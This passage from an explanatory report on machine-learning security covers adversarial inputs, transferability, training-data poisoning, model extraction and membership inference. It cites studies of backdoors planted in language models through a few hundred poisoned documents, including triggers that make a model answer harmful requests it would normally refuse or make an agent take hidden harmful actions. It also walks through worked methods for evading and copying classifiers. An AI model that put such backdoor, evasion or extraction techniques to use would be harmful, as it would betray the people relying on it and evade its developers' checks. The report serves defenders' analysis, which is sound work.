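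The order of the list does not suit every system. McGraw and colleagues write that most common learning systems, especially classifiers, stop learning before they go into use, and for these the third most important risk hardly exists. A hospital that trains a model on patient records might put data confidentiality first, but the list puts it fifth. The owner of a factory system that reads only its own well-guarded sensors may have little reason to start with altered inputs. A reader with little time who works down the list from the top could spend that time on the wrong problems.

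A general list also can't include dangers that depend on what a particular organisation does with the output. "Error propagation" is a useful reminder to look at the programs that receive the photo checker's labels, but only somebody who knows about the suspension rule can see that the rule will suspend honest sellers who have many photos.

McGraw and colleagues write that every design deserves its own analysis and offer theirs as a head start. McGraw told Dark Reading, in *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, that the work was mainly about identifying risks rather than addressing them. The Institute's newsletter *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks can't show whether an AI system is secure and recommends cleaner training data and good assurance processes instead.

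The reader therefore still has to match the nine components to a real system, decide which of the risks apply, and choose controls for them. For the photo checker, this means finding out what share of the training photos came from sellers, whether the model keeps learning from new uploads, and which other programs act on its labels.

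## Altered inputs: one attack pattern across many kinds of model

Evasion attacks, which rely on altered inputs, come first in McGraw and colleagues' list of top risks. Researchers have tried them on models as different as decision trees and neural networks, often with the same training data. Evasion is therefore a good way to test whether a weakness in one method also exists in others.

Early studies of altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples, concerned spam filters and other simple classifiers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, cites work from as early as 2004 and describes a sharp rise in interest after researchers showed, around 2014, that deep neural networks were also vulnerable to them.

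### Evasion as an attack pattern

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, which covers most of what an attack pattern needs.

The attacker wants the model to give a wrong output for an input of their choice. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong, because a photo of a knife that only just gets past the marketplace's checker would be blocked after a slight change to the checker's threshold.

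The attack has two main preconditions. The attacker must be able to change the input while keeping it fit for its purpose. Shoppers must still recognise the knife in the photo, and a spam message must still advertise its product. In a malicious PDF file, the attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove any. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the model. Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everything about it. They also consider one who knows only what kind of model it is and how it represents its inputs, but who can collect similar data.

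The attacker typically works out which changes to an input would move the model's score most, then makes them, up to some limit. An attacker who can't see the model works out the changes on a substitute model trained on similar data. The attack produces a wrong output for that one input and leaves the model unchanged.

This pattern is not specific to any learning method. Biggio and colleagues' method for finding the changes requires only that the model's score vary smoothly with the input, and they worked it out for linear classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks. They found that detectors of malicious PDF files built with these techniques were easy to evade. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that a stand-in model was enough to evade support vector machines reliably. A decision tree's score jumps instead of varying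 smoothly, but according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, attackers can get around this with more complex techniques or a smoother stand-in.

### Why small changes add up

The weakness is easiest to explain in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

`score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ`

Suppose that the photo checker is a model of this kind, that the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and that a positive score means "knife". If the seller changes each input xᵢ by an amount dᵢ, the score changes by:

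`w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ`

Now suppose that no input may change by more than ε in either direction. Each term can then move the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. It moves the score down by the full amount if the seller lowers the inputs with positive weights by ε and raises those with negative weights by ε. All the terms then push in the same direction, and the largest possible change in the score is:

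`ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)`

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the original photo scored 0.5, the altered one scores −0.5, and the checker's verdict changes to "no knife". No pixel's brightness has changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the number of inputs. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the same changes would move the score by only 0.01. The effect also depends on the direction of each change. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and the seller moved each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. This helps explain why a model can work well on a grainy photo and fail on one that looks almost perfect.

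Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this derivation and tested it on logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% on normal images. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. Changes this large are visible, but people can still read the digits. In their example with a large neural network that classified colour photographs, changes of less than 1% of the range altered the label.

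The derivation does not show that every linear model with many inputs is easy to fool, because it holds the average weight fixed, and a model with more inputs may give each one less weight. A shift of 1.0 also matters less when the scores usually lie far from the threshold.

### Networks, trees and support vector machines

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same kind of alteration on neural networks. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to typical examples it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal digits. A marketplace that sends uncertain cases to an employee would probably catch such errors. But simple RBF networks are poor at recognising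 new examples that differ much from the ones they have learned.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 images that all seven models had classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make each model misclassify it. They measured the size of a change in four ways, including the number of changed pixels and the largest change to any one pixel.

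Two of the models combined many decision trees. They misclassified only 0.20% and 0.25% of normal test images, against 1.5% for the linear models, yet they were the easiest to evade on all four measures. A tree checks whether a pixel is above or below a fixed value, so a tiny change to a pixel near that value can send the image down a different branch. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares each new image with stored training examples, seemed the hardest to evade. However, Kantchelian and colleagues could compute the smallest successful change exactly for the trees but only approximately for the neural network and this support vector machine, so those two may be easier to evade than they seemed.

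They also tried to strengthen one of the tree models by adding more than 11 million altered images to its training over 1,000 rounds. The new model was the most robust of all when measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change, but it was easier to evade than before on the other three measures. An analyst told only that a supplier had "hardened" a model could therefore misjudge how well it resists an attacker who makes faint changes across the whole photo.

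These results support the claim that many methods can be evaded. They don't show that the methods fail for the same reason, because the researchers searched separately for changes that would fool each model.

### The same altered input on different models

Transferability is the tendency of an attack made against one model to work on another. It helps attackers, who can prepare an attack using their own model, and gives researchers some evidence about whether two models share a weakness.

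Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often images altered to fool one model also fooled others. They trained a deep neural network, a logistic regression model, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a k-nearest neighbours model on the same 50,000 images of handwritten digits. They then made a set of altered images for each model and tested every set on all five models and on a combined system that gave the most common of the five answers.

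Images altered to fool one model often fooled others too, which matters for anyone who relies on a different model as a backup. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images made for the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The tree was the easiest model to fool, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the images were made for. Combining models by voting gave only partial protection, since the combined system still misclassified 44.14% of the images made for logistic regression.

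Some pairs of models shared few failures. The neural network misread between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on the set, and k-nearest neighbours also resisted attacks made for other methods. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that machine learning is vulnerable to such attacks regardless of the models' structure. That seems too strong, given how rarely some of the attacks fooled the neural network.

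The size of the changes complicates the comparison. By the measure Papernot and colleagues used, changes to images averaged 1.05% for the decision tree and 11.5% for the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. Images made for the tree may have transferred badly because the changes were so small. The tree's own high error rates may partly reflect a general fragility like the one Kantchelian and colleagues found, rather than anything it shared with logistic regression.

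In a related experiment, five models were trained with each method on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks on one logistic regression model worked on the others more than 94% of the time, and attacks on one neural network worked on the others at least 49% of the time. The rates were generally lower for the other three methods. Two models trained with the same method therefore won't necessarily fail on the same inputs.

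Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through commercial services at Amazon and Google, without using knowledge of the underlying models. After 800 queries to each service, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of their altered images and the Google model 88.94%. The stand-in was a logistic regression model, and Amazon turned out to use logistic regression too, so the Amazon result is weak evidence of transfer between methods. Google had not disclosed which method it used.

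Altering a model's inputs has been compared to SQL injection, and the recommended defense is for systems to check their inputs. The comparison is limited because an altered photo is still an ordinary photo, with no special character that a program could look for, as it could look for a quotation mark in a surname.

### Near-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues think different models share the weakness because most of them behave almost linearly. Engineers build neural networks largely from parts that respond linearly because such networks are easier to train. If networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier, they will have similar effective weights, and the same alteration to an input will push all their scores in the wrong direction.

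On this account, logistic regression, linear support vector machines and most neural networks should share the weakness, while strongly curved models such as RBF networks should be largely free of it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with digits altered to fool a neural network. When a linear model also misclassified one of these digits, it gave the same wrong answer as the original network 84.6% of the time. When an RBF network misclassified one, it gave the same wrong answer 54.3% of the time. They expected a difference in this direction, but 54.3% is still far more than guessing among nine wrong digits would produce. They suggest that the RBF network also behaves linearly to some extent, and they accept that near-linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

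Decision trees are a harder case for the near-linearity explanation. Their scores change in jumps, so they are far from linear, yet Kantchelian and colleagues found them easier to evade than neural networks. Near-linearity may still explain why the other methods are weak, but it can't be the only cause of evasion.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. Many neural networks divide their inputs into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper found that an image and its altered version lay in different regions, and that the network changed regions more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, which requires both images to lie in the same region. A looser version could still hold, because a surface made of many small flat pieces can be nearly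 flat overall.

### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict the label, which can include faint patterns that people don't notice but that do occur more often in pictures of, say, cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these "non-robust features" because a small change to the picture can remove or reverse them.

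Their main experiment used a collection of small photos in ten classes. They made tiny changes to a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained neural network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photos with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the usual way and about 10% for guessing. In another version, they chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of the pictures consistently matched the wrong label. The new network still got 43.7% right.

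If the tiny changes had only exploited quirks of the original network, a new network could hardly have learned anything useful from them. The result is strong evidence that the changes contained real information about cats and dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from which they removed as many of these features as they could. A network trained on it in the ordinary way classified 85.40% of normal photos correctly. Under a weak attack, it classified 48.20% correctly, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original data. Only the data differed, so the data must account for at least part of the weakness.

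On this account, two models share the weakness to the extent that they have learned the same fragile features, whatever their internal structure. One altered photo could fool both a decision tree and a neural network trained on the same photos, but might fool only one of two neural networks that rely on different features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of neural network on the pictures mislabelled by the fixed rule. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these pictures.

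However, all five were neural networks, so the test provides no direct evidence about trees or support vector machines. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that evasion can have other causes. They mention work by Preetum Nakkiran, who made alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Networks trained on those altered images did not become good classifiers, as we would expect from Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transferability.

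The features may be partly recognizable to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an altered image. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a nearly linear model could be adding up many fragile features, but they have different practical implications. If near-linearity is the main cause, the marketplace should look at what type of model it has. If the features are the main cause, it should pay more attention to which photos the model learned from, and switching to another method trained on the same photos may help less than it hopes. The evidence somewhat favours the features account, because it can accommodate the trees and because changing only the data made a network harder to fool, but the question isn't settled.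 *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked whether transfer is inevitable between accurate models that are each easy to fool. They began with evidence that it is common. Every model has a boundary at which its label changes. They measured how far digit images were from the boundaries of a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. An alteration that moves an image slightly past one boundary will therefore usually move it past the other too.

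They also made alterations without using any model at all. They took the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each image some way from its own average towards the other. People could still read the digits easily, but all four types of model did worse:

| Model | Correct on normal digits | Correct on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
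| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would get about 50% right, so the first three models had become useless. The attack didn't use any details of the models, which makes the experiment some of the best evidence that different methods can share a weakness through their data. The convolutional network, a type of model designed for images, held up much better, so the method still affected how serious the weakness was.

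Tramèr and colleagues then built a case in which attacks do not transfer. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel reveals the digit by itself, so the linear model could not use the mark. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit, so it came to rely on the mark. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other.

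This disproves the general claim that attacks must transfer between accurate but fragile models. The result fits the features account well, because the two models had learned different features from the same images. The mark was artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a similar effect occurs in any real dataset.

Training on altered inputs can also reduce transfer. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger version of their neural network partly on altered digits, it misread 19.6% of the altered digits made for the original version. Tramèr and colleagues found a more limited benefit. In their tests, such training roughly doubled the average gap between two networks' boundaries, from 0.32 to 0.63, but alterations of size 5 on the same scale still crossed both. A photo checker trained this way may therefore resist faint retouching but fail against somewhat heavier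 retouching that shoppers would still accept.

The attacker's goal also affects whether an alteration works on a second model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study of large image models in which it was easy to find alterations that made a second model wrong, but alterations meant to produce a particular wrong label rarely produced that label in the second model. This distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because there is only one wrong label to produce. The seller needs only "no knife", so the difference doesn't protect the photo checker.

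### Large models that read text and images

Most of the comparisons between methods used small models and pictures of digits, so their transfer rates are a poor guide to large language models or to vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) reviews published attacks on image classifiers and recent attempts to make language models misbehave. It concludes that transfer depends heavily on how similar the models' architectures are and on domain shift, meaning differences between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. The review offers no new benchmark results, so it is more useful for deciding which systems to test together than for estimating how often an attack will transfer.

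The linear derivation also applies less directly to text, because a seller can't change a word by 1% the way they can darken a pixel by 1%, and a reader may notice a different word. Prompt injection doesn't need tiny changes, since a plainly worded instruction in a product page may be enough.

The older experiments on pictures still suggest that two marketplaces renting different vision-language models should find out whether the suppliers trained the models on similar pictures, and then try the same altered photos on both.

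## Poisoned training data across learning methods

Unlike an altered input, poisoned training data changes the model. Researchers have poisoned support vector machines, linear regression models and large language models, and have measured how much bad data the attacks needed. An analyst would like to know whether the amount needed for one method helps predict the amount needed for another.

### Poisoning as an attack pattern

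*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two goals of poisoning attacks. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model's predictions worse in general. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to cause certain wrong predictions without affecting the others. Backdoors are integrity attacks. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase or a mark on a picture, and then gives the response the attacker planted.

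A competitor who wanted to ruin the marketplace's photo checker might try an availability attack by adding many wrongly labelled photos to the training data. The marketplace would probably notice, because the checker would do worse in tests. A knife seller would prefer a backdoor. If the training data included photos of knives with a certain sticker, labelled "no knife", the network might learn to pass any photo with the sticker. It would still block other knives and do well in tests, because the test photos wouldn't show the sticker.

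Both attacks work only if the attacker's material reaches the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* identifies two vulnerable kinds of classifier, those that keep learning during use and those that developers retrain on data collected during use. The attacker may also need to control the labels, which is harder if employees assign them. As with evasion, an attacker who can't see the training data can use a stand-in model. The damage lasts until the developer removes it or trains a clean model.

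Researchers classify backdoors differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues count backdoors planted through data as data poisoning, while *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2023) lists backdoors separately, as code that an attacker adds to the model.

### Means, medians and learning rules

Suppose a program estimates the usual price of a paperback by averaging 99 honest reports, which have a mean of £10. If someone adds a false report of £1,010, the total rises from £990 to £2,000, and the mean of the 100 reports is £20, double the original estimate.

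The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, barely moves, from the 50th honest report to halfway between the 50th and the 51st. A false report of £1 million would have had the same effect. To push the median above every honest price, the attacker would need at least as many false reports as there are honest ones.

For the mean, the size of the error follows a simple formula:

`shift = share of false reports × (false value − honest mean)`

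Here the shift is 1% × £1,000 = £10. With 9,999 honest reports instead of 99, the same false report would move the mean by only 10p, and the attacker would need about a hundred of them to double the estimate. The size of the false value matters as much as the share of reports that are false. If the program rejected every price above £20, one false report among 100 could raise the mean by no more than 10p.

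The mean and the median are simple learning rules. The mean is the number that minimises the total squared error, and the median minimises the total absolute error. Squaring makes an error of £1,000 count a million times as much as an error of £1, so one extreme value can dominate the mean. Ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, has the same weakness because it also minimises squared errors.

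### Two early demonstrations

Before 2012, researchers had studied poisoning only for simple programs that detect unusual events. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended it to support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier. They trained the classifiers to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from only 100 images. They then copied an image of one digit, gave the copy the other digit's label and gradually adjusted it in the direction that most increased the model's errors. In their example runs, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the wrong label alone did.

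As with the mean, the harm could keep growing as the planted image moved further from the real ones, so Biggio and colleagues limited that distance. Their figures come from a tiny training set in which one image was about 1% of the data. More planted images raised the average error further, but the results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew the training data, which Biggio and colleagues accept is usually unrealistic. The attacker chose the planted image's label too, whereas a spammer can send any message but may not control how other people mark it.

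Jagielski and colleagues tested four kinds of linear regression on data about drug doses, loans and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training data. Although every planted value had to lie within the range of the real data, the mean squared error rose to as much as 155.7 times its original value.

The drug data concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots and is dangerous in the wrong dose. In the worst-affected kind of regression, 20% poison changed the predicted dose by about 139% for half of the patients and by about 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The attacks did less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fitted badly even without poison. The same proportion of poison can therefore have different effects on different datasets, even when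 the learning method stays the same.

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence called TRIM. It trains a model on part of the data, keeps the examples that the model predicts best, trains again on those, and repeats this until the result stops changing. Planted examples that pull the model away from the clean data tend to fit badly and drop out. In most of the tests, the final error was within 1% of the error without poisoning. The defender must estimate the number of planted examples beforehand, and most of the data must be clean.

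Older methods that limit the influence of extreme values did far worse than TRIM. Statisticians designed these methods for accidental errors, such as one absurd price, and the methods may still fail when an attacker plants a group of examples with plausible prices.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Studies of language models had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers generally train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to attack a larger model.

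Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common guideline for efficient training, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

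Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the largest model's tokens would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

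Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

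The paperback example suggests how a backdoor might escape dilution by clean data. Suppose the program keeps a separate average for each genre, and an attacker invents a genre and submits all the prices in it. No number of honest reports about crime novels would change that average. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text may work somewhat like the invented genre. This is only an analogy, since a neural network doesn't store its knowledge in separate categories. Souly and colleagues don't establish the cause, though they mention that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

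The threshold of 250 poisoned documents does not hold for all backdoors. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts in their main experiment, so the threshold there could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

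### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of whether the number of poisoned examples also determines success for a more complex behaviour. They fine-tuned a tool-using model to take a hidden, unwanted action when a trigger was present, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. The share still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually misbehaved without the trigger too.

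Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data produced success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who knew exactly how many poisoned examples were in the training data might still be unable to predict whether the attack would succeed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered the question about later training. They poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. A backdoor that made the agent take a harmful action survived this training and worked better in larger models. But for one type of trigger, the success rate fell from 20% of test prompts when 0.1% of the text was poisoned to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.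 Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, although each poison level was tested in only one training run.

Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together. The two also changed together in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which reports that a backdoor in a model that writes chip designs worked 45.51% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned and 97.01% of the time with 10%. Neither result contradicts the claim that the number matters, because neither experiment separated the effect of the number from that of the share.

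The share may still be the better measure for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

`damage ≈ C × (share of corrupted text)ᵃ`

The values of C and a changed with model size and training length, so even this formula doesn't give one dose for all language models. It does fit the paperback example, in which honest reports dilute false ones when they are all averaged together.

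### From one method to another

Support vector machines, linear regression and language models use very different mathematics, but all of them learned from whatever examples the attacker supplied. The photo checker and the shopping assistant can share this weakness if both learn from untrusted data.

The amount of poison needed for an attack does not carry over from one learning method to another. In *TARE* (2026), a backdoor attack on an image classifier failed in all five runs with 0.5% poison and in all five with 1%. The standard image dataset it used has 50,000 training images, so 1% is 500 images, twice the number of poisoned documents that was enough for a model with 13 billion parameters. A different training procedure might have given a different result, so the marketplace can't use either figure as a safe limit for its own photos.

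A more basic weakness of TRIM is that it relies on planted examples fitting the model badly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the opposite in neural networks with backdoors, which usually learn the poisoned examples more easily than the clean ones, so most of the examples with the smallest errors are poisoned. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes the backdoor as a second task that the network learns beside its main one, so the planted examples need not conflict with the honest data. If the marketplace kept only the photos that its network fitted best, it could throw out honest photos and keep the ones with the sticker.

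Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. This check works even if nobody has found the poisoned data. It is less useful for the photo checker, because "no knife" is also the correct label for nearly every photo, so an employee would have to look at the photos again to find the wrong labels.

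## Queries that copy a model or reveal its training data

In model extraction and membership inference, the attacker only needs to send inputs to a trained model and read its outputs. Unlike poisoning, these attacks do not change the model or its training data. They can be attempted against any service that answers outsiders' queries, whatever learning method it uses, but their success varies widely. Researchers have copied some models exactly for a few cents, while attempts to identify the training texts of large language models often do little better than guessing.

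### Two attacks with one precondition

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and works out a model that would have produced them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes three motives: to avoid paying for each query, to learn about private training data, and to find inputs that evade the model, since inputs altered to evade a copy often evade the original too. Brink and colleagues add that attackers can use a copy to learn which type of attack would work best.

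In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record guesses whether it was in a model's training data. They send the record to the model and judge whether the output is more typical of a record the model was trained on or of a new one. The guess may be harmless if the record is a photo of a tent. But if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. Kiribuchi and colleagues list five related ways of getting information about training data. One is data extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to output the training data itself.

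Both attacks depend on how much the output reveals. A spam filter might return only "spam", or it might add that the probability of spam is 92.4%. In 2016, the machine learning services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities, which made extraction much easier.

### Solving for a logistic regression model

Suppose that a spam filter uses logistic regression with two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the message contains a link and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. The total is the log-odds of p, so anyone who sees the probability can reverse the conversion:

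`ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b`

The attacker knows x₁ and x₂, because they wrote the message, and can calculate the left-hand side from the filter's answer. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b. Three messages are enough:

| Message | x₁ | x₂ | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, unknown sender | 0 | 0 | 62.2% | 0.5 |
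| Link, unknown sender | 1 | 0 | 92.4% | 2.5 |
| No link, known sender | 0 | 1 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

The first message gives b = 0.5. The second gives w₁ + 0.5 = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + 0.5 = −0.5, so w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate its output without querying the filter. For a message with a link from a known sender, the log-odds are 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 81.8%.

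A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so the attacker needs d + 1 queries, each giving an equation that doesn't follow from the others. Sending the same message twice, for example, would waste a query.

Rounding the probabilities offers little protection in this example. If the filter gave only whole percentages (62%, 92% and 38%), the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, which are close enough to the real values for most purposes.

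Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regression models trained on several public datasets. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so spending more on collecting data doesn't make the resulting model more expensive to copy.

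### Neural networks and decision trees

The same approach works for small neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, much as a developer does in training. The attacker may end up with only a close approximation of the original model.

Decision trees need a different technique because their probabilities change in jumps. Every input that reaches the same leaf, or endpoint, gets the same label and probability, so the attacker can use this pair to recognise the leaf. They vary one feature at a time and watch for the pair to change. If the spam probability jumps from 71% to 93% when the number of links rises from three to four, the tree must test whether an email has more than three links.

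The table gives some of Tramèr and colleagues' results. The last column shows how often the copy and the original gave the same label on test records.

| Target | Size | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with five classes | 530 unknown numbers | 530 | 100% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 unknown numbers | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| Decision tree for credit decisions | 26 leaves | 1,150 | 100% |
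| Decision tree for spam | 219 leaves | 21,808 | 99.70% |

The attack on trees can miss a split if two leaves share the same label and probability. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs of label and probability, and the basic attack produced a copy that agreed with it on 92.45% of test records. A second version of the attack left some features blank. BigML's service answered such queries from the point where the tree could go no further, which let the attackers trace the tree from the top. This copy agreed with the original on every test record.

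Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML. Copying a digit classifier hosted by Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07.

An obvious defence is to return only the label. For two-class logistic regression models, an attacker needed an average of 41 queries without this defence and 827 with it to make a copy that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. A determined attacker could still make that many queries. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the defence on decision trees.

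Extraction can also reveal training data. Kernel logistic regression calculates its outputs by comparing each new input with stored training examples, so an attacker extracting the model also solves for those examples. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted a digit classifier of this kind, the copy revealed individual training images. An ordinary logistic regression model stores only weights, so the same attack would not directly expose its training records.

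The attacks worked on methods with very different internal structures, and the equations explain why. This is better evidence that a finding applies to other methods than the fact that one diagram fits many systems. But the models were small, and the neural network had only 2,225 unknown parameters, while a large language model has billions.

### One layer of a commercial language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of several OpenAI models by a related method. A language model processes a prompt through many layers and ends with a list of h internal numbers. Its last layer turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

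`scores = W × internal numbers`

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. The attacker can exploit the fact that the vocabulary is usually much larger than h. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five words and h = 2. Each prompt produces five scores, but every list of scores is a combination of the same two columns of W. Once the attacker has two independent lists, every further list is a combination of those two. The attacker finds h by counting the independent lists. The lists also reveal W itself, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

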